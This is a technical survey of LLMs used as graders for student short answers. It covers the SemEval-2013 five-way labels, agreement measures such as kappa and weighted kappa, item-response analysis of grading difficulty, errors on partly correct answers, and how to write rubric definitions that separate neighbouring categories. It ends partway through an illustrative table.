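# Rubrics and Decomposed Grading for LLM Graders

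## Grading categories, rubrics and how grader errors are measured

An LLM grader is a large language model prompted to assign a grade or label to an answer. LLM graders often confuse categories with similar definitions, such as by marking an answer correct when a teacher would call it partially correct, or the reverse. Researchers have proposed two remedies. One is a better rubric, which is a set of written instructions explaining how the categories differ. The other is to replace the single overall judgement with smaller questions about relevance, correctness, contradiction and completeness, and to derive the grade from the replies. Comparing these remedies requires terms for what graders do and a way to calculate how often they are wrong.

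### What a grader receives and returns

The simplest grading prompt contains three texts: the question, the student's response, and a reference answer to compare it with. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, gave these texts to 17 openly downloadable models and asked each to choose one of five labels. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, added a fourth text, the rubric that comes with the dataset. Some graders return a number instead of a label, or a verdict on each requirement with a sentence of explanation.

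Graders have three main uses, the oldest of which is marking students' work. The second is scoring what other models write. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models compare machine-written answers with reference answers on 1,994 items, while three human experts scored the same items as 0, 0.5 or 1. The third is training, where the grader's score is the reward that a model learns to increase. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, covered all three uses with one tool, which they used to grade college chemistry answers, evaluate reports by AI research assistants, and train a small language model. An error on a borderline answer can give a student the wrong feedback, reorder a ranking of systems, or train a model to give incomplete answers.

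### The five-way labels

Much of the evidence about borderline errors relies on a five-label scheme from *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013), a competition for research teams. The table gives the paper's definition of each label alongside invented answers. The question, also invented, is why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden spoon kept in the same room. The reference answer is that both spoons have the same temperature, but metal draws heat out of the hand faster than wood does.

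| Label | Official definition | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference answer" | They're equally warm, but the metal takes the heat out of your hand quicker. |
| Partially correct but incomplete | "containing some but not all information from the reference answer" | Metal takes heat from your hand faster. |
| Contradictory | "explicitly contradicts the reference answer" | The metal spoon is at a lower temperature than the wooden one. |
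| Irrelevant | "talking about domain content but not providing the necessary information" | Metal conducts electricity and wood doesn't. |
| Non-domain | "does not include domain content" | I don't know, I was away that day. |

A student might write that metal takes heat from the hand faster because it is colder to begin with. This answer is half right and half wrong, and the definitions in the table allow two labels for it. In an earlier paper on the same data, *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012) classed an answer as contradictory, rather than partially correct, if it contradicted any part of the reference answer. They considered treating mixed answers separately but decided against it because such answers were rare in their data. A grader given only the 2013 wording does not have this rule.

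The five labels describe different kinds of answer rather than points on a scale from best to worst. Dzikovska and colleagues (2012) matched each label to a kind of error and to what a tutor would do next. A student with a partially correct answer should fill in the gaps, while a student who has contradicted the reference answer needs to change the answer rather than expand it. An irrelevant answer calls for a hint towards the right concepts, and a non-domain one may be a sign of frustration. Correct ranks above partially correct, but whether a confident misconception is worse than a true remark about something else depends on what the marking is for. When the competition's organisers merged the five labels into three, they kept correct and contradictory and put everything else under "incorrect". Partially correct answers therefore shared a class with non-domain replies such as "you are stupid",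 one of the organisers' own examples. Deng and colleagues also treat the labels as separate kinds of answer, and for that reason reject correlation as a measure on this scheme.

Categories are neighbours if their definitions are close enough that a borderline answer could fall in either. On this reading, "partially correct" has three neighbours. A partially correct answer could also be graded "correct" if it is nearly complete, "contradictory" if one detail may be wrong, or "irrelevant" if it is doubtful whether the student got anything right.

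Two collections of student answers have these labels. Beetle contains answers that undergraduates typed to a tutoring program about basic electricity and electronics. It has 56 questions. Dzikovska and colleagues report about 3,000 answers, but the counts in their label table add up to roughly 5,200. SciEntsBank has about 10,000 test answers from North American children in grades 3 to 6, covering 197 questions in 15 areas of science. In the training portions, about two fifths of the answers in each set are correct. Contradictory answers make up 27% of Beetle and 10% of SciEntsBank, while irrelevant answers make up 3% of Beetle and 22% of SciEntsBank. Only 23 of the nearly 5,000 training answers in SciEntsBank are non-domain, too few for results on that label to mean much. The organisers left the label out when they averaged scores across categories.

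### Holistic and decomposed grading

In holistic grading, the grader considers the whole rubric and makes one overall judgement. In decomposed grading, it makes several smaller judgements, called sub-decisions, and a rule combines them into a grade.

Annotators of the Beetle dataset first decided whether a remark was about the subject matter and then gave a single verdict on its correctness, which is close to holistic grading. SciEntsBank's original annotators worked from reference answers broken into facets, each roughly a pair of key terms and the relation between them. For each facet, they judged whether the student had understood it, contradicted it, said something related to it, or not addressed it. Dzikovska and colleagues (2012) then used rules to convert these judgments into one of five labels. Any contradicted facet made the answer contradictory. Otherwise, an answer with every expected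 facet was correct, one with some of them was partially correct, and one with none was irrelevant. People then checked the irrelevant answers for non-domain ones. SciEntsBank, one of the standard tests of holistic LLM graders, therefore has labels that came, at least originally, from decomposed grading.

A criterion is a single requirement that a grader can check separately, such as whether an answer says that metal draws heat faster than wood. A category is one of the grades an answer can receive, such as "partially correct". An answer may meet some criteria and fail others, but it receives only one category. One of the datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used has 1,240 student responses to four chemistry questions, with a total of 27 yes-or-no criteria across the questions. Criteria can also have ordered levels, such as a five-point rating of helpfulness, or unordered options.

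A grader can read a long list of criteria and still return one overall grade, so a long list alone does not make the grading decomposed. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the model in a separate call, so that a good impression on one does not influence the verdict on another. Cong and colleagues suggest that splitting the five-way labelling decision into sub-decisions on topical relevance, correct content, contradiction and completeness may help, but they did not test this.

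### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each true category received each predicted category. The 2012 paper by Dzikovska and colleagues includes one for a simple pre-LLM program that classified SciEntsBank answers by the words they shared with the question and the reference answer. Of the 1,431 answers whose true label was partially correct, the program labelled more as correct (553) than as partially correct (497). It labelled another 272 irrelevant and 109 contradictory.

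Accuracy is the share of answers on the table's diagonal, where prediction and truth coincide. For this program it was 2,236 out of 5,251, or 43%. That sounds like a start until one notices that calling every answer correct would have scored 40%. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

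Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which equals accuracy when one of the two "graders" is the set of true labels, and $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of answers that the first and second grader put in category $k$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The word-matching program has a $p_e$ of 0.31, which gives a kappa of 0.17, while a grader that calls every answer correct has a kappa of exactly 0.

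Papers on the five-way labels also use F1, which is calculated separately for each category. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers given a label that should have received it) and recall (the share of answers that should have received the label that did). Macro-F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For partially correct answers, the program's precision was 0.38, its recall 0.35 and its F1 0.36.

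Correlation is a poor substitute for any of these. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical grader that scores everything 0.3 points below the human experts. Its correlation with them could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. Of their 54 models, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, and 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

Plain kappa also has a weakness, because it treats all disagreements alike. Suppose 100 answers fall into three ordered categories, and graders A and B each label 80 of them correctly. The rows below are the true categories.

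| True category | A: incorrect | A: partial | A: correct | B: incorrect | B: partial | B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (30) | 25 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Partially correct (40) | 5 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Correct (30) | 0 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Grader A only confuses adjacent categories, while Grader B judges every partially correct answer correctly but marks a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right 20 times. Both graders use each category as often as it occurs, so $p_e$ is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34 for each. Both therefore have the same accuracy, 0.80, and the same kappa, (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70, even though they make different kinds of errors.

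Quadratic-weighted kappa can. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) uses it to set model scores against human ones, in this form:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that one grader put in category $i$ and the other in category $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two graded independently, and $N$ is the number of categories. With three categories, a one-step error has a weight of ¼ and a two-step error has a weight of 1. The denominator is 0.48 × ¼ + 0.18 = 0.30 for both graders, because independent grading would produce one-step errors on 48% of answers and two-step errors on 18%. Grader A's numerator is 0.20 × ¼ = 0.05, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.83. Grader B's numerator is 0.20, which gives 0.33.

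*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) treats weighted kappa above 0.80 as strong agreement. Grader A would meet that threshold even though a fifth of its grades are wrong, all at a boundary between neighbouring levels. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern on four graded criteria: exact agreement was only 38–58%, but agreement within one step was 85–93%. Weighted kappa therefore gives little weight to the errors that matter to anyone trying to fix confusion between neighbouring levels. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adds that the value shifts with the distribution of scores, and that the fixed squared penalty may not match what the rubric's levels mean. If a pass depends on the line between partially correct and correct, a one-step error there changes the outcome.

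The weights also make sense only for labels with a true order, which the five-way labels lack. A copy of SciEntsBank on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face codes correct as 0, contradictory as 1 and partially correct as 2. Using those codes in the formula would make the penalty for calling a correct answer partially correct four times the penalty for calling it contradictory. Plain kappa and the confusion matrix are safer for these labels.

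### Where a boundary lies when the instructions are words

Unlike a cutoff score, a verbal rubric only loosely fixes an LLM grader's decision boundary, the place where answers stop receiving one label and start receiving the next. In the 2013 definitions, for example, the word "complete" is mainly what separates correct from partially correct. The definition doesn't settle whether a student must state that two spoons have the same temperature or whether the grader may take this as understood because they lay in the same room. The model may apply one reading consistently or switch between them, and the person who wrote the prompt can find out only by running borderline answers through it. Cong and colleagues suspect that current prompts leave such boundaries unclear. Each extra label adds more boundaries, and when Deng and colleagues went from two labels to five on SciEntsBank, their grader's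 accuracy fell from 76% to 57%.

Human graders have to interpret the same loose words. One SciEntsBank question asks how the pupils separated salt from water, and the reference answer is that the water was evaporated, leaving the salt. In the Hugging Face copy, "I let the water evaporate" and "The water dried up" are both labelled correct, though neither mentions the salt left behind. The single word "Evaporate" is labelled partially correct. So is an answer about leaving the water in a cup overnight, but one about letting it sit in a dish for a day is labelled irrelevant. Each label may have a reason, but it would be hard to write a rule that reproduced all of them. When Dzikovska and colleagues checked a sample, they similarly found that some answers labelled correct left out parts of the reference answer, because the label reflected a teacher's view of what the student had understood.

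Agreement figures are consistent with this. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 on Beetle and 0.73 on SciEntsBank's facets. The experts in the study by Han and colleagues averaged 0.80 with one another, after passing a 350-task pilot that required 80% accuracy.

In school exams, a difference of a mark or two between examiners can change the grade of a script near a grade boundary, but not of one in the middle of a wide grade. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* describes a large study of blind double marking by Ofqual, the exams regulator in England. An examiner from the general pool and a senior examiner each marked the same script, and the senior examiner's mark counted as definitive. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That’s the good news…* (2019) charts the chance that a script with a given mark receives the definitive grade. The grade boundaries are visible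 in the curve, and only marks above about 85 or below about 20 carried a fully reliable grade.

The "true" labels in a confusion matrix have the same weakness, including in the cells that count the LLM grader errors discussed here. A second teacher might have agreed with grader A on some of its 20 mistakes. Very high agreement with human experts does not settle whether a grader is reliable either. Four of the models that Han and colleagues tested agreed with the experts more closely than the experts typically agreed with one another, and the researchers could not say whether those models were more reliable than people or were oversimplifying judgements that ought to be difficult.

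## Where LLM graders confuse one category with the next

A grader's overall accuracy doesn't show which answers it got wrong, so it is a poor guide to rewriting the prompt. If most errors lie between "correct" and "partially correct", a sharper definition of completeness might help, but it wouldn't help a grader that confuses "irrelevant" with "contradictory", or correct a dataset whose labels are wrong. Three recent studies located the errors by sorting answers by difficulty, changing the number of labels, and sorting answers by quality. Sorting by difficulty and adding labels both lower scores arithmetically, regardless of how the grader behaves, so that effect has to be removed before interpreting the rest of the drop.

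### Sorting answers by difficulty

Cong and colleagues borrowed their method from educational testing. Item response theory takes a table of right and wrong responses and estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In their study, the 17 LLM graders are the test-takers and the student answers are the questions. A grader scores 1 on an answer if it picks the dataset's label and 0 if it picks any of the other four. The probability of a 1 is

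$$P(y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j+u_{i,t(j)}), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of grader $i$ and $b_j$ is the difficulty of student answer $j$. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between them into a probability, which is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. The last term, $u$, is the grader's bonus or penalty on $t(j)$, the question that answer $j$ responds to. It allows for graders that are unusually good or bad at a particular question.

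Cong and colleagues fitted the model by searching for the values that made the observed successes and failures most probable, with a penalty on large values. Without a penalty, an answer that all 17 graders got wrong would have infinite difficulty. The penalty on $u$ is five times as heavy as the others, so ability and difficulty account for as much of the pattern as they can.

They then ranked the answers by difficulty, divided them into five equal-sized groups, and calculated each grader's accuracy on each group. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest on both datasets. The table gives the SciEntsBank results for five of the graders.

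| Grader | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 49.9% | 5.8% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 2.1% |

OpenChat-3.5 was five points less accurate than Phi-3-medium overall, but it labelled nearly three times as many of the hardest answers correctly. On Beetle, it labelled 67% of the second-hardest group correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B labelled almost none correctly. Graders whose accuracy fell steeply on one dataset also tended to fall steeply on the other, with a correlation of 0.84. This may be partly because all graders end up with low accuracy on the hardest answers, so those that start higher drop more.

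As answers got harder, the graders also labeled more of the correct, contradictory, irrelevant and non-domain answers as "partially correct". They often labeled partially correct answers as "correct". Cong and colleagues interpret the first error as a default that graders use when evidence is weak or mixed, since it lets them mark an answer as on topic without making a stronger judgment. They interpret the second as optimism about ambiguous answers.

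The difficulty estimates come from the same errors that the accuracy figures count. In a model of this form, an answer's difficulty depends almost entirely on how many graders got it right. "The hardest fifth" therefore means roughly "the fifth that the most graders got wrong", so low accuracy there is almost true by definition. The 17 graders averaged about 40% on SciEntsBank. Suppose that all the answers were equally hard and that every grader had a 40% chance of getting each one right. Some answers would still look harder than others by luck, and sorting them by estimated difficulty would give an average accuracy of about 57% in the easiest fifth and about 24% in the hardest.

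The five graders in the table did worse than 24%, so some answers are probably harder than others. Cong and colleagues found better evidence by splitting the graders at random into two halves and estimating the answers' difficulty separately from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.79 on both datasets, so eight or nine graders' errors largely predict which answers the others get wrong. An unbiased curve would also require measuring one half's accuracy on answers sorted by the other half's errors.

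Sorting by error also affects the drift between labels. A correct answer lands in the hardest group only if most graders gave it another label, and "partially correct" is the obvious alternative. Partially correct answers in that group must also have been mislabelled by most graders, and "correct" is one of the neighbouring labels. One would therefore expect movement in both directions even if graders merely placed that boundary inconsistently, with no default to the middle and no optimism. The relevant figure is the share of *errors* in each group that go to "partially correct", because the share of all answers given that label will rise as errors do. Cong and colleagues describe the errors as increasingly concentrated there, so the default is probably real, though sorting may exaggerate it.

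A mislabelled answer looks just like a hard one. If a correct answer were labelled "irrelevant" by mistake, a good grader would score 0 on it, and so would most others. The answer would then look hard in both random halves. If 5% of the labels were wrong and nearly all of those answers landed in the hardest fifth, they would make up almost a quarter of it. Dzikovska and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic conversion of SciEntsBank's original annotations into five labels "was not perfectly accurate". Four of the organisers went through about 100 examples together to agree on a standard, and one of them then checked all the test answers. They did not have the resources to check the training answers.

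None of the features tested explains much of why some answers are harder to grade. The strongest correlate of difficulty was a separate language model's estimate of how far the student's answer follows from the reference answer, at −0.30 on SciEntsBank and −0.26 on Beetle. That accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The estimate also does not reflect whether the answer is complete. "Metal takes heat from your hand faster" follows entirely from the reference answer about the two spoons but leaves out half of it. A rough count of missing parts of the reference answer barely correlated with difficulty (0.13 and 0.04).

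The 17 graders were small, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. Based on the counts on Hugging Face, marking every SciEntsBank answer correct would score about as well as the average grader, and only eight graders clearly beat that score. A grader that weak may mix up neighbouring categories as part of a much more general tendency to mislabel answers.

Finally, scoring each label as right or wrong treats a near miss the same as a large error, a limitation that Cong and colleagues point out. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the graded response model, a version of item response theory that keeps all the steps of a rating scale and estimates where each begins. That could show which boundary a grader misplaces, but only on an ordered scale such as marks out of seven.

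### What adding labels does to the score

Deng and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on SciEntsBank with two, three and five labels. From two labels to five, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and kappa from 0.51 to 0.34. With five labels, the grader's most common error was confusing partially correct answers with correct ones. It also marked many irrelevant answers as partially correct and was more lenient overall than the human annotators. Deng and colleagues conclude that such models are highly effective at binary grading but struggle with the finer distinctions of partial credit.

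Some drop in performance is inevitable as the number of labels grows. A grader that judges a contradictory answer to be irrelevant is right under the two-label scheme, where both count as incorrect, but wrong under the five-label scheme. Chance agreement also falls, from 51% with two labels to 42% with three and 30% with five, given the label frequencies of the test answers.

Kappa helps to separate these effects. Rearranging its formula gives the chance agreement behind Deng and colleagues' own figures, which is 0.51 for two labels and 0.35 for five. If kappa had stayed at 0.51, accuracy with five labels would have been

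$$0.35 + 0.51 \times (1 - 0.35) = 0.68$$

On this reckoning, the lower chance agreement accounts for 8 of the 19 points lost, and 11 remain.

Even those 11 points need not mean that the grader became worse at recognising a correct answer. In five-way labelling, the grader has to decide whether an answer is correct, as in the two-way task, and also what is wrong with it if it is not. Suppose the grader still separated correct from incorrect answers 76% of the time, with equal numbers of errors in each direction. Out of 100 answers, it would rightly accept 30 and rightly reject 46. To reach 57% overall, it would have to choose the right label for 27 of the 46 rejected answers, or 59%. Always choosing "irrelevant" would be right for just under half of them. The published figures are therefore consistent with the whole fall coming from mistakes about what is wrong with incorrect answers.

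Anyone with the raw predictions can test this by merging the five predicted labels into correct and incorrect and comparing the resulting score with 76%. A similar score would mean that the new errors all confuse one kind of wrong answer with another. A lower score would mean that the extra labels made the grader worse at judging correctness, perhaps because it now labelled some answers "partially correct" that it would otherwise have accepted.

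Much simpler programs' scores fall by about as much when there are more labels. In the 2013 competition, Dzikovska and colleagues ran their word-matching program on the Beetle and SciEntsBank test sets. Its average F1 was 0.68 with two labels, 0.54 with three and 0.44 with five. (The two-label figure is a macro-F1, while the others weight each label by its frequency.) The median entrant's score fell from 0.68 with two labels to 0.45 with five. Qwen scored higher than these programs, but the fall in its scores is ordinary for this data, so it is weak evidence that LLMs have any special difficulty with partial credit.

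Going back to two labels would not remove the confusion that Deng and colleagues saw most often, either. Their two-label scheme counts partially correct answers as incorrect, so it still separates them from correct ones, and mistakes between the two are among the remaining 24% of errors. Merging can hide errors when the confused categories fall under the same label. *RefGrader* (2025) tested LLM graders on proofs from mathematics competitions, marked from 0 to 7. Most wrong marks were close to the right one, and the graders were generous to weak and partly correct proofs. Sorting the marks into only correct and not correct would have made the same graders look good, because a proof that deserves a 1 but gets a 3 is still far from the top mark.

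### Errors on partly correct answers

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM graders that answered a list of yes-or-no questions instead of giving one overall label. Israeli high-school students had explained in Hebrew how carbon monoxide from smoking, or a shortage of red blood cells, makes exercise harder. The rubric had ten criteria, each marked present or absent. Each criterion had its own prompt for each question, which gave instructions and examples and told the LLM to ignore everything else in the answer. Each LLM judged every criterion three times, and the majority verdict counted.

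The test set had answers from 152 students to both questions. A biology education expert who had written the rubric supplied the reference verdicts. The researchers compared these with the verdicts of a second human expert, three LLMs (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5), and a set of small classifiers trained on answers from 669 earlier students. For each answer, they counted how many of the ten criteria a grader had judged differently from the first expert. The table shows the average count for the smoking question, grouped by how many criteria the answers met. Each LLM prompt had ten examples unless otherwise noted in the heading.

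| Criteria met | Second human | Trained classifiers | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 2.17 | 3.17 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 2.96 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

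All the LLMs did well on perfect answers to this question, and GPT-5.2 beat the trained classifiers on them. On both questions, the GPT models usually misjudged more than two of the ten criteria when an answer met four to seven of them. The second human grader averaged no more than 0.67 errors at any level. That grader's average on the smoking question rises slightly at the middle levels, but small differences mean little with 152 answers spread over 11 levels.

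Could the hump in the middle be an artefact, like the low accuracy in the hardest fifth? Here the sorting uses the expert's verdicts and not the graders' errors, which removes the earlier problem. A second possibility is that partly correct answers simply offer more opportunities for error. Suppose that a grader misses a criterion that is present with probability $\alpha$ and credits one that is absent with probability $\beta$. If an answer meets $c$ criteria, the expected number of errors is

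$$c\,\alpha + (10-c)\,\beta$$

This is a straight line in $c$, so constant error rates cannot produce a hump. GPT-4o's figures at the two ends imply that $\beta$ is 0.06 and $\alpha$ is 0.018, which would give 0.35 errors on an answer that meets six criteria. The actual figure was 2.43, about seven times as many. Each yes-or-no decision must therefore be harder in partly correct answers, presumably because students who only partly understand the topic write sentences that don't fully state the point.

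One of the prompts asks whether the student mentions a change in the rate or amount of energy production, and in effect tells the grader to give 1 if so and 0 if not. Suppose a student writes, "his muscles don't get what they need, so he gets tired." Deciding whether that counts as a mention of energy is a boundary judgment, like deciding between "correct" and "partially correct." Splitting the grade into ten criteria replaced one boundary with ten, and each needs its own definition. The study did not include a holistic version of the same graders, so it cannot show whether splitting the grade reduced or increased the errors. It does show that a fully decomposed grader can still do badly on partly correct answers.

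Claude's errors on the anaemia question follow a different pattern. In answers that met none of the ten criteria, it wrongly credited 5.6 on average, and in answers that met all ten, it missed 2.2. A straight line between these values predicts 3.9 errors for an answer that meets five criteria, and the actual figure was 4.0. Error rates were therefore high across the whole range, which suggests a general fault in how Claude handled those prompts rather than a problem at the boundary. On the smoking question, Claude was the best of the LLMs. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues call its behaviour erratic and note that the prompts came from earlier work with GPT-4o.

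LLMs also have difficulty grading partly correct work in physics. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared LLM and human marks for handwritten solutions and found that marks varied most between models when the solutions were imperfect. In electromagnetism, an early slip carries through the later steps, and a grader has to decide how many times to penalise it. Grading errors were smaller and more consistent in classical mechanics, where students' mistakes are easier to trace to a single step.

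### Telling the causes apart

Noisy labels, vague definitions, a weak grader and too few examples could all produce errors near a boundary, and an average error doesn't show which is responsible. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) gives an example from two computer-science exams. Gemma-3-27B gave none of 570 students a zero on the first question and had a mean absolute error of 11.55. GLM-4-32B gave 273 of them a zero but had a lower error, 9.66. Counting how many students with a zero on the first question scored anything on the second separated the faults. By this count, of 19 runs with strict prompts, the model gave zeros across the board in five, gave them selectively in five, and was uniformly harsh in nine.

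The selective zeros were harder to explain. The researchers checked two runs by hand and found that 20% and 43% of the zeros came with a written rationale that listed partial credit. This suggested that the instruction to be strict conflicted with the instruction to award partial credit. But when the researchers removed the partial-credit breakdown from the prompt, the problem got worse in all five model families. Sorting errors into types helps, but a proposed cause still has to be tested by changing one thing at a time.

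Noisy labels are worth checking for first, because they distort every other test. Two people should grade the most disputed answers without seeing the dataset's label. If they agree with each other but not with the label, the label is probably wrong. The released versions of SciEntsBank and Beetle have only one grade per answer, so checking their labels requires new grading. Padó and Padó (2021) left both datasets out of their study of human disagreement, *Determinants of grader agreement*, for the same reason. In the six collections they used, the share of answers on which two graders differed by at least half the available marks ranged from 4% (a quiz on US citizenship) to 23% (a programming course). Graders agreed more often on correct answers and on short ones. The steady second expert in the biology study may therefore be unusual, and a dip in the middle categories is not always due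 to the LLM.

If the labels hold up, the next thing to check is the prompt's wording. The test is to give the exact text to people who know the subject but have had no training with the rubric's author. If they disagree over the same answers as the LLMs, the text is unclear. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a clear case from the Thai bar exam. A candidate reached the right result and applied the right exception but did not cite the section of the code that contains it. One examiner gave the answer 1 mark, and two others gave it 7 and 8. The grading regulation supports both readings. Three LLM judges also noticed the missing citation and gave marks in the tier just below the 7 and 8.

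The second expert in the biology study does not pass this test, because they had trained with the rubric's author and had a short refresher before grading. Their agreement shows that someone who knows the author's conventions can grade the answers consistently, but not that the prompts contained those conventions. The trained classifiers, which could learn the conventions from 669 students' graded answers, also made fewer mid-range errors than the GPT models.

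Some definitions are plainly vague. The scale in *RefGrader* gives 5 for "one small flaw" and 6 for "negligible issues", so a grader has to guess how small a flaw must be to be negligible. Other definitions overlap. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of adjacent levels in *ALICE*, a collection of 16,572 German school answers with a rubric for each question. The descriptions rarely contradicted each other, but a lower level might require X or Y and a higher one X and Y, so an answer with X and Y fits both levels. The grade then depends on an unstated rule that the highest level met counts.

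If, given the same text, untrained people agree and the LLM does not, a weak grader is a more likely cause than a poor definition. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), people and 17 LLMs rated the same machine-written summaries. Judging whether a summary was consistent with its source was harder for the LLMs, while judging its coherence was harder for people. Cases that are hard only for LLMs suggest a problem with the grader, and cases that are hard for both suggest a problem with the definition. Running the same prompt on a stronger model is a quicker check. In the biology study, GPT-5.2 was no better than the older GPT-4o, which suggests the problem wasn't simply a lack of ability, though the prompts may have suited GPT-4o better. Repeating the prompt on the same model, as Deng and colleagues did, reveals unstable verdicts but not a misreading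 that the model makes every time.

If too few examples caused the hump in mid-range errors, adding examples to the prompt should shrink it. GPT-4o's average number of errors on the smoking question fell from 1.89 with two examples to 1.50 with four, and was still 1.40 with ten. On the anaemia question, it fell from 2.01 to 1.47 with six examples and 1.38 with ten. Most of the improvement came by the sixth example, and the mid-range errors were still above two. More examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap with the second human.

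Examples and definitions can supply the same missing information, so it helps to test them separately. If adding one sentence about what counts as a mention of energy removes as many errors as adding several examples, the definition was the problem. The choice of examples also matters. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues picked five positive and five negative examples at random, without trying to include borderline cases. They suggest using more examples from mid-quality answers. Swapping these in for some of the random ones would test the effect of that choice without making the prompt longer.

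## Writing category definitions that separate neighbours

When subject experts disagree over the same answers as an LLM grader, the rubric's wording is the likely cause. Rewriting the rubric usually makes it longer, and experimental results are mixed on whether this helps. Longer rubrics have improved grading considerably on short factual answers. On essays they have helped little, and with some models they have made grading worse. Much depends on whether the added sentences define the boundaries between neighbouring categories.

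### What a definition needs at a boundary

A grader that can recognise good and poor answers may still be unable to classify one in between. A rubric helps with these cases by defining each category, stating the feature that distinguishes it from its neighbour, giving examples from both sides of the line, and including a rule for answers that seem to fit two categories.

Definitions can overlap even when their writers try to prevent it. In *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading*, Šindelář, Prášil and colleagues (2026) set out to create training data for automatic graders of PISA, the OECD's international test of teenagers. They had an LLM define full, partial and no credit for each question and told it that the definitions must not overlap. A second LLM checked each rubric and returned it with criticisms until it passed, and every rubric passed within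 the ten rounds allowed. But the instructions described partial credit as at least partially correct reasoning and no credit as little or no correct reasoning, so an answer with a little correct reasoning fits both. Two LLMs can agree that a rubric has no overlap without testing it on borderline answers.

The distinguishing feature is often easier to find by starting from the mistake a grader might let through. Maloo (2026), *KWBench*, is a set of 223 professional tasks for testing language models. Each task comes with a note on the one realisation that separates a correct analysis from a plausible wrong one. In one task, sales staff keep handing over inaccurate data. A plausible but wrong analysis proposes a better process, when the actual problem is that the incentives make inaccurate entries the rational choice. A grader with that note can look for one specific idea instead of judging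 how thorough the analysis seems.

Some criteria also need a list of accepted wordings. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) describes a physics rubric that gives credit for using conservation of mechanical energy. The detailed version accepts several forms of the equation, and also accepts terms such as "Energy" on their own. This settles many borderline cases, but it makes the criterion lenient, because a student who mentions energy without saying that it is conserved could get the credit.

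Sometimes nobody can name a feature that separates two neighbouring categories. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to define five levels for each quality being graded. Some of the distinctions were too fine for even expert humans to apply accurately, so the Salamandra developers switched to two levels in those cases. Merging categories loses detail, but that detail may not have been reliable.

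### Rewriting a vague definition

Consider again the question about the metal and wooden spoons. Suppose the rubric defines "partially correct" as "shows some understanding but is not complete" and keeps the 2013 definitions for the other labels. Three changes make it usable:

1. **Name the points.** The reference answer makes two: the spoons have the same temperature, and metal draws heat from the hand faster. A correct answer makes both, and a partially correct answer makes exactly one.
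2. **Say what counts as making a point.** The student must say in some form that the temperatures are equal. Mentioning that the spoons were in the same room is not enough. For the other point, the student must say that heat leaves the hand faster, and naming a property of metal is not enough. The comparison with wood can go unstated.
3. **Add a rule for mixed answers.** An answer that states the opposite of either point is contradictory, whatever else it gets right.

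The table shows the effect of each change on five invented answers. "Partial" is short for "partially correct".

| Student's answer | Vague definition | Points named | What counts | Mixed-answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal takes heat from your hand faster. | Correct or partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| They were in the same room, and metal takes heat from your hand faster. | Correct or partial | Correct or partial | Partial | Partial |
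| The metal isn't really colder, it just pulls your warmth away quicker. | Correct or partial | Correct or partial | Correct | Correct |
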